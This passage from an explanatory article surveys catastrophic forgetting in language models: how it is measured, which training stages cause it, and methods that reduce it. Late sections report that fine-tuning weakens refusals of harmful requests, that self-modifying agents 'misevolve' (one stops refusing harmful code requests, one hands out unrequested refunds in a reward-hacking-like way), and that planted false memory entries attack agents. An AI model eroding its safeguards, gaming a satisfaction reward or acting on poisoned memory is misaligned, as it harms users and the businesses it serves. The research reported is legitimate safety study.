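McCloskey and Cohen's network was tiny, had no training before the ones sums, and was given no old sums while it learned the new list. Later researchers changed these conditions. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly argued in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995) that a network can learn new items without disrupting old ones if it learns slowly and the new items are mixed with others. They proposed that the brain works this way, with one region storing new memories quickly and replaying them to another that changes a little each time. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a workshop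 report, describes another approach, in which a researcher named Hetherington first trained the network on a large body of similar items.

A modern language model has far more in common with Hetherington's networks than with the 1989 network, because it is trained on an enormous amount of text before fine-tuning. The addition experiment shows that forgetting can be fast and nearly total, but it is a poor predictor of how much a large pretrained model will forget.

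### Counting individual answers

The simplest way to measure forgetting is to give a model the same test before and after training and subtract one score from the other. This can hide losses that are offset by gains. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after an update. It may have lost 120 of its old correct answers and gained 120 others. The gains don't help a user who relied on one of the lost answers.

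*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the answers one by one. It defines forgetting as the share of all questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. The share that went from wrong to right is called *backward transfer*, or the gain. In the example, both are 12%.

Some of those changes are only luck. A model that scores 70% on four-option questions probably knows about 60% of the answers and guesses the remaining 40%, getting a quarter of the guesses right. Harmon and colleagues estimate the forgetting that guesswork alone would produce as

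chance forgetting = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

where k is the number of options. Here the formula gives (0.3/3) × 0.3, or 3%, which leaves 9% as the corrected figure.

The correction for guessing can be too small. If a model knows the same 60% of answers before and after training, and guesses at random among four options on the rest each time, 0.4 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5% of its answers will change from right to wrong without any forgetting, but the formula subtracts only 3%. Real models often repeat their wrong answers, so the shortfall should usually be smaller. As a check, Harmon and colleagues ran the tests with several random seeds and made a stricter count using only questions on which two runs agreed. The two measures rose and fell together across the tests.

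Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can also miss abilities that a model gains and then loses during training. Harmon and colleagues cite earlier work on "temporal forgetting", in which a model stops solving problems that it could solve partway through training. If the model also failed such a problem at the start, this comparison counts the problem as never learned.

### Knowledge that comes back

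A network that gives a wrong answer may still retain some of what it learned. Hetherington measured forgetting by *savings*, a method from the psychology of memory that compares how long a learner takes to relearn something with how long it took to learn it the first time. If a network needed 50 passes to learn the ones and only 5 to relearn them, its weights must have retained much of what it had learned.

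*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) applied a similar idea to language models. Its experiments used invented biographies, so the researchers knew exactly which facts a model had been trained on and when. The model learned to answer questions about one group of people and then about a second group. Within the first 150 updates of training on the second group, its accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained it on half of the first group. This also restored most of its correct answers about the other half, even though the retraining data did not mention them. The facts must still have been in the weights, and training on the second group had disrupted how the model used them. The paper calls this kind of loss, which brief retraining can reverse, *spurious forgetting*.

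The imaginary support company could run the same check on its ticket classifier by retraining it on 20 old data-deletion requests and testing it on 200 others. It would also need to give the same training and test to a model that had never learned the category, because 20 examples might be enough to teach the category from scratch. Only the difference between their test scores would indicate how much the classifier had retained.

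Changing the prompt can also reveal abilities that a model appears to have lost. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) found that fine-tuning biases which task a model infers from a prompt. They recovered some of these abilities by translating the prompt into a language that rarely appeared in the fine-tuning data.

A user receives the same wrong answer in either case, but spurious forgetting may need only brief retraining or a better prompt to repair. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish the two, since it records only whether an answer was correct.

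### Forgetting across the training of language models

A company usually builds a language model in stages. The first produces a *base model*, which continues text but does not reliably follow requests. In later stages, the company may train the model on a large body of code or mathematics, teach it to follow instructions (*instruction tuning*), or train it to reason at length before answering. Harmon and colleagues measured forgetting across all of these stages in nearly 30 pairs of models, each made up of a released model and the version it started from. Most pairs came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 3 to 32 billion weights, and a few came from Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. They tested the models using 18 public benchmarks, which covered subjects including law, medicine, logic puzzles and olympiad mathematics.

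The table shows some of the results. Each figure is a percentage of all test questions, after the correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

| Training added | Model | Known before | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instructions | Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instructions | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
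| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 72.3 | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, little data | s1.1 7B | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, little data | LIMO v1 32B | 74.3 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, much mixed data | OpenThinker3 7B | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, much data on code | OpenCodeReasoner 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, much data on mathematics | OpenMath2 8B | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon and colleagues count 10–20% as moderate forgetting and less than 10% as low. Most of the widely used models fell in the low range or just above it, and many gained more than they lost. QwQ-32B, for example, forgot 1.1% of the mathematics problems that required a written answer and gained 54.8%.

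These percentages are out of all questions, so they understate how much of its knowledge a model lost. Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B forgot 8.2% of all questions, which is 14% of those it had known. OpenMath2 forgot 53% of the questions it had known.

Many of these changes do not show up in the averages. On liberal-arts subjects, the estimated knowledge of Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B fell only slightly, from 74.2% to 73.0%, even though the model had forgotten 6.6% of the questions and gained 5.7%.

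Losses were often largest in the group of tests labelled "culture", where Llama 3.1 Instruct forgot 25.3% of all questions and Qwen2.5-Instruct 7B forgot 16.5%. The group contains only two tests, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on recommending films, so the results are weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

Larger models forgot a smaller share of what they knew. Among Qwen2.5 models, the share of known answers forgotten after instruction tuning fell from 17% with 3 billion weights to 9% with 32 billion. After training on code, it fell from 13% to 9%. The raw percentage forgotten after code training did not fall steadily, because the larger models knew more to begin with and had more to forget.

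How much a model forgets seems to depend more on the breadth of its training data than on the training method. Reasoning models trained on a mixture of subjects generally forgot less than those trained only on code or mathematics. Harmon and colleagues found no consistent difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on worked solutions. Models with small training sets forgot little, but losses among those with large sets ranged from 1.3% to 28.8%, so the amount of data alone explains little.

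How far the weights moved did not predict forgetting either. Harmon and colleagues treated a model's weights as one vector and divided the length of the change by the length of the original vector. By this measure, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B moved 87% and forgot 7.6% of the questions, while an early 7-billion-weight version of OpenThinker moved only 1.8% and forgot 12.6%. These results are consistent with the quadratic formula for forgetting, which depends on curvature as well as distance.

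### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Many of the apparent losses came from the way a model answered. The code-trained models seemed to forget far more when Harmon and colleagues gave them plain questions in a chat format than when the prompt included worked examples. Such a model might respond to a question about a president with a block of code that had the answer somewhere inside it. When the options in a question were numbers, OpenCodeReasoner sometimes gave the number instead of the option's letter. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B, which lost 21.4%, often failed to follow the requested format and occasionally produced random text in several languages.

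To reduce this problem, Harmon and colleagues used a second language model to find the intended answer in each reply. This shrank the most extreme results but left the general pattern in place. They also gave base models worked examples in the prompt, but tested instruction-tuned models without them. Comparisons between a base model and an instruction-tuned model therefore mix the effects of training and of a different prompt. OpenMath2 may be one such case, because its starting scores match those of the Llama base model.

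An answer in the wrong format is still a failure if other software has to read it. The support desk's classifier might identify the right queue but reply "this looks like a billing matter" instead of "billing", so that the ticket never reaches the billing queue.

### Why other experiments find more forgetting

These results contrast with much of the earlier research, which Harmon and colleagues summarise. One study they list reported a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after a language model was fine-tuned on one task after another. In that study, forgetting worsened as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights, the opposite of the trend in the Qwen2.5 family. But another study found a loss of only about 2% on the same exam, and a third found that most models kept improving.

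The counting method cannot explain the gap, because counting individual answers reveals more forgetting than comparing averages. It should have made the new results look worse than the old ones.

Differences in training data explain this better. A typical continual-learning experiment trains a model on several narrow tasks one after another, without mixing in old or general data. Companies that build general-purpose models tend to use broad mixtures, which repeatedly train many of the model's earlier abilities. The exceptions in the new results, OpenMath2 and OpenCodeReasoner, fit this explanation well because they were trained on narrow data and forgot as much as the older experiments would suggest.

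Selection probably contributes too. Developers test many versions of a model and release the ones that do well, so a version that forgot badly may never reach the public. Laboratory results usually include every run.

Harmon and colleagues compared finished products that differ in data, size, starting point and training method. They could not change one of these while holding the rest fixed, so their explanations remain tentative. Even so, a company that fine-tunes its deployed model every week on whatever data came in is training under conditions closer to those of the older experiments than to Alibaba's, and it should expect more forgetting than the table shows unless it broadens its data.

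### Where in the network the damage lies

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes in a set of numbers and outputs a new set, called its *activations*. Researchers can compare the activations of the old and new models on the same text to see which layers have changed. In a more demanding test, *activation patching*, they replace one layer's activations in the new model with saved ones from the old model and check whether the old answers return. If they do, changes at or before that layer contributed to the forgetting.

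Lundstrom-Imanov (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, reports using both methods on ten models with public weights, after training on code, then mathematics, then medical questions. The paper locates the greatest damage in the middle layers, mainly in the blocks that process each word separately, and reports that attention in the early layers became more diffuse. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on other words in the text.)

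There are strong reasons to doubt these findings. The paper also reports forgetting in ten closed commercial models after the same sequence of fine-tuning, but it describes access only to their outputs and never explains how they were fine-tuned. Llama 4 Scout also has exactly the same score on code, 35.1%, in two different comparisons, one after training on mathematics and the other after training on mathematics and then medicine. The methods are reasonable, but someone else needs to repeat the results before engineers use them to decide which layers to protect.

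An older study of image classifiers, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu's *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), found instead that the layers nearest the output changed most and caused most of the forgetting. Returning those layers to their earlier weights restored much of the lost accuracy. Where forgetting occurs may well depend on the kind of network and on how the new task differs from the old one.

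### Refusals that weaken

Developers train chat models to refuse certain harmful requests. Later training can damage this ability, as it can any other, and ordinary tests of knowledge will not detect the damage.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary datasets of instructions and answers, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often. One dataset raised the rate for Meta's Llama 2 chat model from 0.3% to 16.1%. Deliberately harmful examples had a much larger effect, but the result for ordinary data matters more to a company that only wants its model to do a job better. Both models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current ones.

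The order of training also affects forgetting. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, whose curvature measurements support the theory of flat valleys, compared safety training followed by a different kind of task with the reverse order. It found that models forgot the safety training more in the first case than they forgot the other task in the second. Adding safety training early and then fine-tuning for months is therefore riskier for a company than adding it last.

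On Harmon and colleagues' "safety and truth" tests, OpenMath2 forgot 19.5% of all questions and LIMO v1 forgot 2.9%. The tests use multiple-choice questions about ethics, law, common misconceptions and unsafe content. A model can choose the right answer and still comply with a harmful request in conversation, so these figures don't measure whether a model refuses such requests.

### Agents that change themselves

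An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs or issuing refunds. Some agents modify themselves as they work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses the word *misevolution* for cases where such changes lead to unintended harmful behaviour. It examined changes to four parts of an agent: its weights, its memory of past tasks, the tools it writes or collects, and the sequence of steps it follows. Problems appeared with all four, including in agents built on some of the strongest models then available.

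One of the clearest results comes from a coding agent that saved records of its earlier work and consulted them on later tasks. Using these records reduced the share of harmful coding requests it refused in a standard test from almost all to little more than half. This was not catastrophic forgetting as defined for training, because the agent's weights had not changed, so comparing checkpoints would not have revealed the problem.

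The paper also describes a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds to satisfied customers. The agent then starts offering refunds to customers who have not asked for them. This is close to reward hacking, with customer satisfaction as the reward.

These tests ran in constructed settings, often with requests chosen to provoke failure, so they do not measure how often deployed agents fail in this way. They still matter for planning a rollback, because restoring old weights will not undo a change in the agent's notes or tools. Operators need saved copies of those too. If an agent's experience is used to retrain a shared model, the damage can also spread to others that use the model.

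### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn something new. This is called *loss of plasticity*, and a network can have either this problem or forgetting without the other. Researchers test for forgetting with old questions. To test for plasticity, they train the network on a new task and compare its progress with that of a fresh network given the same data.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long sequence of small tasks. In each task, the same network learned to tell apart a different pair of object types. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs. The tasks had not become harder, so the network had become worse at learning them.

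*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) extended the same group's earlier work. In one experiment, an image classifier started with five categories and received five more at a time until it had 100. All the earlier images stayed in the training set, so the network did not have to retain anything it was no longer being trained on. For a while it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories, but by the end it did about 5% worse. The problem also appeared in a reinforcement-learning task that simulated walking on ground whose friction kept changing.

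Units that have stopped responding are part of the cause. Many networks contain units that add up their inputs and output the total or 0, whichever is larger. Suppose a unit computes 2x − 10 and x always lies between 0 and 1. The total is always negative, so the output is always 0, and slightly changing the unit's weights doesn't affect the loss. The gradient is therefore 0, and no update will make the unit respond again. Dohare and colleagues found that these dead units accumulated over long training, while the remaining weights grew larger and the activations became less varied.

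During ordinary training, the variety in the initial random weights gradually disappeared. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to new random values. In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (2026), Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues compared this method with resetting individual weights. Resetting weights worked better in small networks and in networks with layer normalisation, a common step that rescales the activations within each layer. In larger networks without that step, the two methods worked equally well.

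Most of these experiments used small networks and very long sequences of changing tasks. A large language model usually goes through only a few training stages, so the same decline may not appear before its owner replaces it. A small model that retrains every hour is at greater risk, since it would go through more than 2,000 data updates in less than three months.

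## Experiments on methods that reduce forgetting

Protecting old abilities tends to make new ones harder to learn, so a fair test of a method has to measure both. Researchers usually compare a method with *joint training*, in which one model trains on all the old and new data together. Few companies can afford joint training every time their data changes, and some no longer have the old data.

### Replay

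Replay keeps a small sample of each old data set and mixes it into later training. Each update then reflects the loss on old data as well as new data, so the gradient works against changes that would damage an old ability.

The imaginary support company could save 40 of each week's 2,000 tickets, or 2%. If it picked them at random, only about one weekly sample in ten would include a data-deletion request, and the classifier could still forget that category. Saving a few tickets from every queue would avoid this problem. Wolfe notes in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs* that engineers usually select examples for their importance or variety.

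Training with replay does not slow a model's responses. The main drawbacks are the storage it needs, which Chen and colleagues rate as high compared with other methods, and a risk to privacy if the sample consists of raw customer records. When a customer asks the support company to delete their data, the company has to search the replay sample too. It could replace the stored tickets with imitations from a generator model, but errors in generated data can build up from round to round. With large language models, Wolfe points out that the original training data are vast and often unavailable, so it is hard to assemble a sample that covers a model's general abilities.

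Engineers must also decide when to replay. Many schedules count updates, but a model changes far more over a thousand updates at a high learning rate than at a low one. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures time by adding up the size of every change to the weights, and treats the total for the first 24 updates as one "day". It replays old examples after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 of these days. The widening gaps come from research on human memory, which fades quickly at first and more slowly later.

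Suppose each of the first 24 updates moves the weights by one unit, and each later update moves them by half a unit. A day is 24 units, so the first four replays come after 24, 72, 168 and 312 updates. If the schedule counted updates instead of weight movement, the replays would come after 24, 48, 96 and 168 updates. During each replay, FOREVER also adds a penalty that pulls all the weights towards their values at the end of the previous task. The penalty grows when recent updates have been large.

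In an experiment in *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026), models lost much of their old knowledge early in a round of training and then recovered some of it as training continued. An engineer who tests an early checkpoint may therefore overestimate the lasting damage. After 25 passes through the new data, replay still preserved more old knowledge than plain fine-tuning, though less than a newer method called CPLUS.

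### Penalties on changing important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no stored examples. Once a model has learned the old task, the method records its weights and estimates how much each one matters to the old answers. Later training then minimises

total loss = new loss + (λ/2) × the sum, over all weights, of Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

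Here wᵢ* is the recorded value of weight i, and λ sets how strongly the method protects the old task. Fᵢ is the weight's *Fisher information*. To estimate it, engineers run old examples through the model, measure how fast the log-probability of each output changes as the weight changes, square that rate and average the results. If a weight barely affects the old answers, its Fᵢ is near 0 and the penalty barely restricts it. For a well-trained model, Fᵢ approximates the curvature of the old loss along that weight, so the penalty resembles the quadratic formula for forgetting.

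The earlier two-weight model shows how this helps. It starts with weights (1, 0) and must learn to answer 0 for the input (1, 1). Its old input, (1, 0), uses only the first weight, so the Fisher values are 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The penalty therefore holds the first weight at 1 and leaves the second free to change. Training ends at (1, −1), which fits both tasks, whereas ordinary training halved the answer for the old input.

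EWC works less well when the old answer depends on a combination of weights, because it scores each weight separately. If the old input had been (1, 1), the old answer would depend only on the sum of the two weights. Raising both by 0.1 would change the answer by 0.2, while raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 would leave it unchanged, but EWC would penalise the two changes equally.

These errors matter more over a long sequence of tasks. Each new task adds its own penalties, so fewer weights can change without a large penalty. The Fisher values describe the old loss near the recorded weights, so they become less reliable as later training moves the model away from those weights.

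The method stores two extra numbers for every weight it protects, or 16 billion for a model with eight billion weights. Chen and colleagues rate the storage needs of penalty methods as low, which is reasonable when the alternative is a large archive of examples. But a few hundred support tickets take up far less space than these extra numbers.

### Low-rank adapters

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. The weights in one part of a layer form a matrix, or table of numbers, W. LoRA replaces it with

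W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a *rank* of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so the two contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The low rank restricts how training can change the layer, which limits both what the model can learn and what it can damage.

Biderman and colleagues tested this trade-off in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), training Llama 2 models on code and mathematics. At commonly used low ranks, LoRA learned the new subject less well than training all the weights did, but preserved more of the model's other abilities. Engineers who keep the adapter separate can also roll back easily by removing it, which restores the original model exactly.

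A company could also train a separate adapter for each task and leave the older ones unchanged. A *router*, a component that examines each input, would then choose which adapter to use. Chen and colleagues think such designs could nearly eliminate forgetting, though storage grows with each new task, answers take slightly longer, and training on one task helps less with the others. The router can also choose the wrong adapter. If it sends a deletion request to the billing adapter, the customer gets a bad answer even though the deletion adapter still works.

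### Replay, penalties and adapters compared

Feng and colleagues compared these approaches on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights. The model learned 15 text-classification tasks in sequence and, in a separate run, 15 tasks that required written answers. Each task had 1,000 training examples, of which the replay methods kept 20 (2%). Every method, including plain fine-tuning, trained adapters.

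In the table, the final score is the average over all 15 tasks at the end of the sequence. The loss is the average drop in score on earlier tasks, measured from just after the model learned each one.

| Method | Final score, classification | Loss, classification | Final score, written answers | Loss, written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.0 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 27.4 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 13.8 | 32.9 | 18.6 |
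| O-LoRA (adapters at right angles to each other) | 54.1 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 17.5 |
| MoELoRA (several adapters and a router) | 35.3 | 13.6 | 25.7 | 11.3 |
| Replay mixed in throughout | 65.1 | 11.4 | 34.6 | 14.1 |
| VBM (replay timed on the model of human memory) | 68.1 | 6.1 | 41.3 | 3.7 |
| FOREVER | 69.4 | 5.0 | 42.1 | 2.9 |
| Joint training | 77.8 | – | 48.2 | – |

Adapters alone did not prevent forgetting, since plain fine-tuning also used them and forgot the most. MoELoRA forgot less than plain fine-tuning but scored no better on classification, because it had initially learned the tasks less well.

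EWC fell further behind mixed replay on the longer sequence. On a benchmark of five classification tasks, EWC scored 51.0 and mixed replay scored 65.8. On the 15-task benchmark, EWC scored 44.8, while replay's score was nearly the same as before. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, but joint training scored about 77 on both, so the longer one was probably not harder overall.

Much of that gap arose because EWC learned the tasks less well to begin with. Adding the points each method lost to forgetting back to its final score gives its average score on a task just after learning it. On the 15 classification tasks, this is about 58 for EWC and 76 for mixed replay. EWC's penalty may not be the cause, since plain fine-tuning, which has no penalty, scores even lower, at about 52. On the written tasks, EWC learned slightly better than mixed replay and finished only 1.7 points behind it.

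FOREVER's advantage over mixed replay reflects both its timing and its penalty, so it does not isolate the effect of the new clock. VBM is a closer comparison because it also spaces its replays to imitate human memory. FOREVER beat VBM by about one point on both sequences, and by 1.6 points on the written tasks with a Llama model of eight billion weights. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from replay itself, with careful scheduling adding a little more.

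These scores cover only the tasks in each sequence, not any loss of the general abilities the model started with. Those abilities matter more to a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model.

Short tests can also fail to separate good methods from bad ones. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) compared 90 configurations of continual-learning methods on sequences of up to 100 tasks. Pilot runs with five tasks showed little difference among the configurations, so the search started with ten tasks and dropped the weaker ones in stages. This took 28% of the training needed to run all 90 to the end. A company choosing a method for weekly retraining could run a similar search on its own past data.

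### On-policy reinforcement learning

Another way to reduce forgetting is to change where the training examples come from. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate a fixed set of answers, often written by people or by another model. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and learns from their scores.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can in a simulator. The reinforcement-learning runs used a success-or-failure reward, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best results on old tasks at each level of success on the new one. The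 old tasks for the language model were six public benchmarks.

Reinforcement learning improved the model on the new task while its scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar performance on the new task, but the model lost much more of its old abilities. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop on the old benchmarks.

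Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training shifts a model's outputs. They measure the shift with the *KL divergence*, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions:

shift = the sum, over all possible outputs, of P_old × log(P_old/P_new)

P_old is an output's probability before training, and P_new is its probability afterwards. The measurement uses only questions from the new task, so an engineer can track it during training without old data.

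Suppose a support assistant answers a question correctly and briefly 60% of the time, correctly and at length 20% of the time, and wrongly 20% of the time. The company fine-tunes it on long answers until it gives a long correct answer 96% of the time, a brief correct one 2% and a wrong one 2%. The shift, measured as the KL divergence from the original distribution of answers to the new one, is 2.19 nats. Reinforcement learning could also reduce wrong answers to 2% while keeping the original ratio of three brief answers to each long one, and the shift would be only 0.30 nats. Both versions are right 98% of the time, but the fine-tuned one has lost nearly all of its brief answers, which were already correct.

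Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for an idealised learner with a right-or-wrong reward, this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the successful solution closest to its starting point. The proof swaps the two distributions when measuring closeness. It also assumes that any mixture of two allowed sets of output probabilities is itself allowed, which is not true of neural networks in general.

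"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" proposes that a model forgets more when further training shifts its outputs on the new task further from those of the original model. The explanation was tested on a small network that recognised handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Further training taught it to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. The size of the shift accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, and the same curve fitted both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the language models, the shift accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

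For the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which set of correct labels would require the smallest shift, and used those labels for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning was about as good as reinforcement learning. The benefit therefore came much more from the choice of answers than from the training algorithm.

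Other measurements predicted forgetting less well in the digit experiment. The change in the weights, scaled by Fisher information as in EWC, accounted for 58% of the variation in forgetting, and the unscaled total change accounted for 34%. This is a reason to doubt that penalizing weight changes is the best safeguard, even when the penalty reflects each weight's importance.

### Replications and objections

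Other researchers have also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Wolfe describes an experiment by Lai and colleagues (2025), who trained a model with seven billion weights on seven tasks involving images, one after another, without replay. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's average accuracy was 54%, and accuracy had fallen most on the earliest tasks. With reinforcement learning, average accuracy came close to that of joint training on all seven tasks.

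The reason for the advantage is less certain. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai's group attributes it to reinforcement learning's use of wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with four methods that trained on either on-policy or outside answers, each with and without wrong examples. Both on-policy methods forgot less, whether or not they used wrong examples.

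*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and its results support the view that on-policy data is important. But it found a weaker link between forgetting and the KL divergence. Across all its models, methods and data sets, the correlation was 0.52, which would account for only 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. The link may look weaker partly because the study estimated each divergence from 100 examples, which adds noise, and because it pooled several models, which can hide a closer relationship within each. Engineers should still run more tests when the divergence is large, and should not rely on a small divergence as proof of safety.

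Harmon and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two methods in released models, though this comparison was less controlled. The result suggests that other choices can matter more than the training method.

Shenfeld and colleagues used models of moderate size and did not test a common form of reinforcement learning that trains on answers from slightly older versions of the model. They also do not explain why a large shift on a new task would damage old abilities.

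On-policy training also needs a trustworthy reward, and it works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. A support assistant that has never seen a new refund rule is unlikely to guess it, so there would be no correct answers to reward. If the model does sometimes succeed, one of the four methods in the chemistry test is a simpler option. The company samples answers from the current model, fine-tunes it on the correct ones, and samples again as the model changes.

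### Fixed weights with an external memory

A model cannot suffer catastrophic forgetting if its weights never change, but it then has to get new knowledge from outside. Tablan and Taylor tested this approach on 97 simulated banking conversations. Their agent attempted each task four times and could always search about 700 policy documents. It also had a memory for rules, which started empty. After each conversation, it turned feedback into a short written rule of the form "when this happens, do that", and it could search these rules during later conversations.

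In one version of the experiment, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. In a final test, each model used the finished memory that the other had built from corrections. The table shows the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Model | No memory | Success or failure only | With corrections | Other model's memory |
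|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% | 31.4% |

With corrections, Mistral solved 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. It solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without a memory. However, after solving a task, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. When it learned from success and failure alone, it repeated its successes 88% of the time but solved far fewer tasks.

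One possible objection is that the agent simply wrote down the answers. Tablan and Taylor reply that the simulated customer behaved differently each time and that the rules helped a second model. The second argument is weak because that model faced the same 97 tasks. The experiment supports using a memory for problems that recur, but it does not measure how well the rules carry over to new kinds of problems.

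The feedback in this test was also always correct, but a real support agent's feedback comes from customers who may not reply and staff who may close tickets under the wrong heading. Each condition ran only once, and Tablan and Taylor work for the company that makes the memory system. An independent test with unreliable feedback would therefore be valuable.

### When memories mislead

Putting unrelated experience into one memory can make the memory useless. In *Routed Continual Learning*, Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) mixed the 97 banking tasks with 301 others, including poker hands, database questions and sales forecasts. They scored four language models on a scale where 1 is the best possible result and, for most tasks, 0 is the result of a reference agent without memory. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.178 with no memory and 0.169 with a single shared history of everything it had done.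 With the same kind of history, GPT-5.6 Sol improved only from 0.130 to 0.168.

Philip and colleagues then added a router, a language model that chooses between separate memories while the agent's weights stay fixed. Before each task, the router reads the request and a short description of every existing memory, then picks a memory or starts a new one. With separate histories, Opus 5 scored 0.340 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.387. Letting the router also choose the kind of memory, such as a list of strategies or a statistical model, raised these scores to 0.401 and 0.464. For all four models, the full system cost 65–72% less to run than the shared history.

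Separating the histories accounted for most of the improvement. The choice of memory type added between 0.002 and 0.076, depending on the model. Philip and colleagues also compared the router's decisions with a fixed assignment that used the true source of each task. The two agreed on both the grouping and the memory type in 79% of cases. The fixed assignment would have raised scores by 0.07 for the two weaker models and about 0.01 for the others. The tasks ran one at a time, so the experiment did not test what happens when many agents write to the same memory at once.

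*Towards Reversible Forgetting* (2026) points out that an agent's knowledge of a company's rules and tools becomes misleading once the company changes them, and proposes moving the outdated knowledge into a dormant store from which the agent can recover it. This would help if an old rule came back into force, but it would not satisfy a legal duty to erase data, because the dormant copy would still exist.

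Condensing a memory to save space can also do harm. Tablan and Taylor cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which condensing an agent's notes lost 60% of the facts and silently removed some limits on the agent's behaviour.

An attacker may also plant a false entry in an agent's memory. In one set of tests in *Forget to Improve* (2026), such attacks succeeded 75% of the time against an agent that kept every entry. A method that scored entries by their net value and dropped the worst cut the success rate to zero and reduced the memory from 287 to 107 kilobytes without lowering accuracy. Dropping the oldest entries instead removed the protection, so shrinking the memory did not by itself make it safer. Some memory systems link related entries, which gives the agent more ways to reach a planted one.

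### Predictive maintenance at Bosch

Most of these experiments used public benchmarks with clear boundaries between tasks. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) instead used maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations over five years. Predictive maintenance means using a model to judge when a machine will need attention. The model had to learn from each new configuration as it entered production and keep working for older ones still being made.

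Joint training is often impractical in such a factory because its machines produce so much sensor data. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a separate study of manufacturing, adds that data-governance rules and the limits of existing systems can prevent a company from keeping old records.

Feuerriegel combined continual-learning methods with robust optimisation, which makes decisions that still work reasonably well when the predictions are somewhat wrong. The experiments compared these methods with alternatives that included plain fine-tuning, online learning (which updates a model as each record arrives), methods for adapting a model to new conditions, and a separate model for each configuration. The continual-learning methods predicted better and reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to these alternatives. This figure comes from experiments on Bosch's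 data and does not measure a fall in Bosch's total maintenance bill.

Continual learning did better than separate models that each handled only one configuration. Those models could not forget other configurations, so part of the gain probably came from applying what a model had learned on older configurations to newer ones. This should help most when a configuration has just entered production and has few records of its own.

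## Experiments with distorted training data

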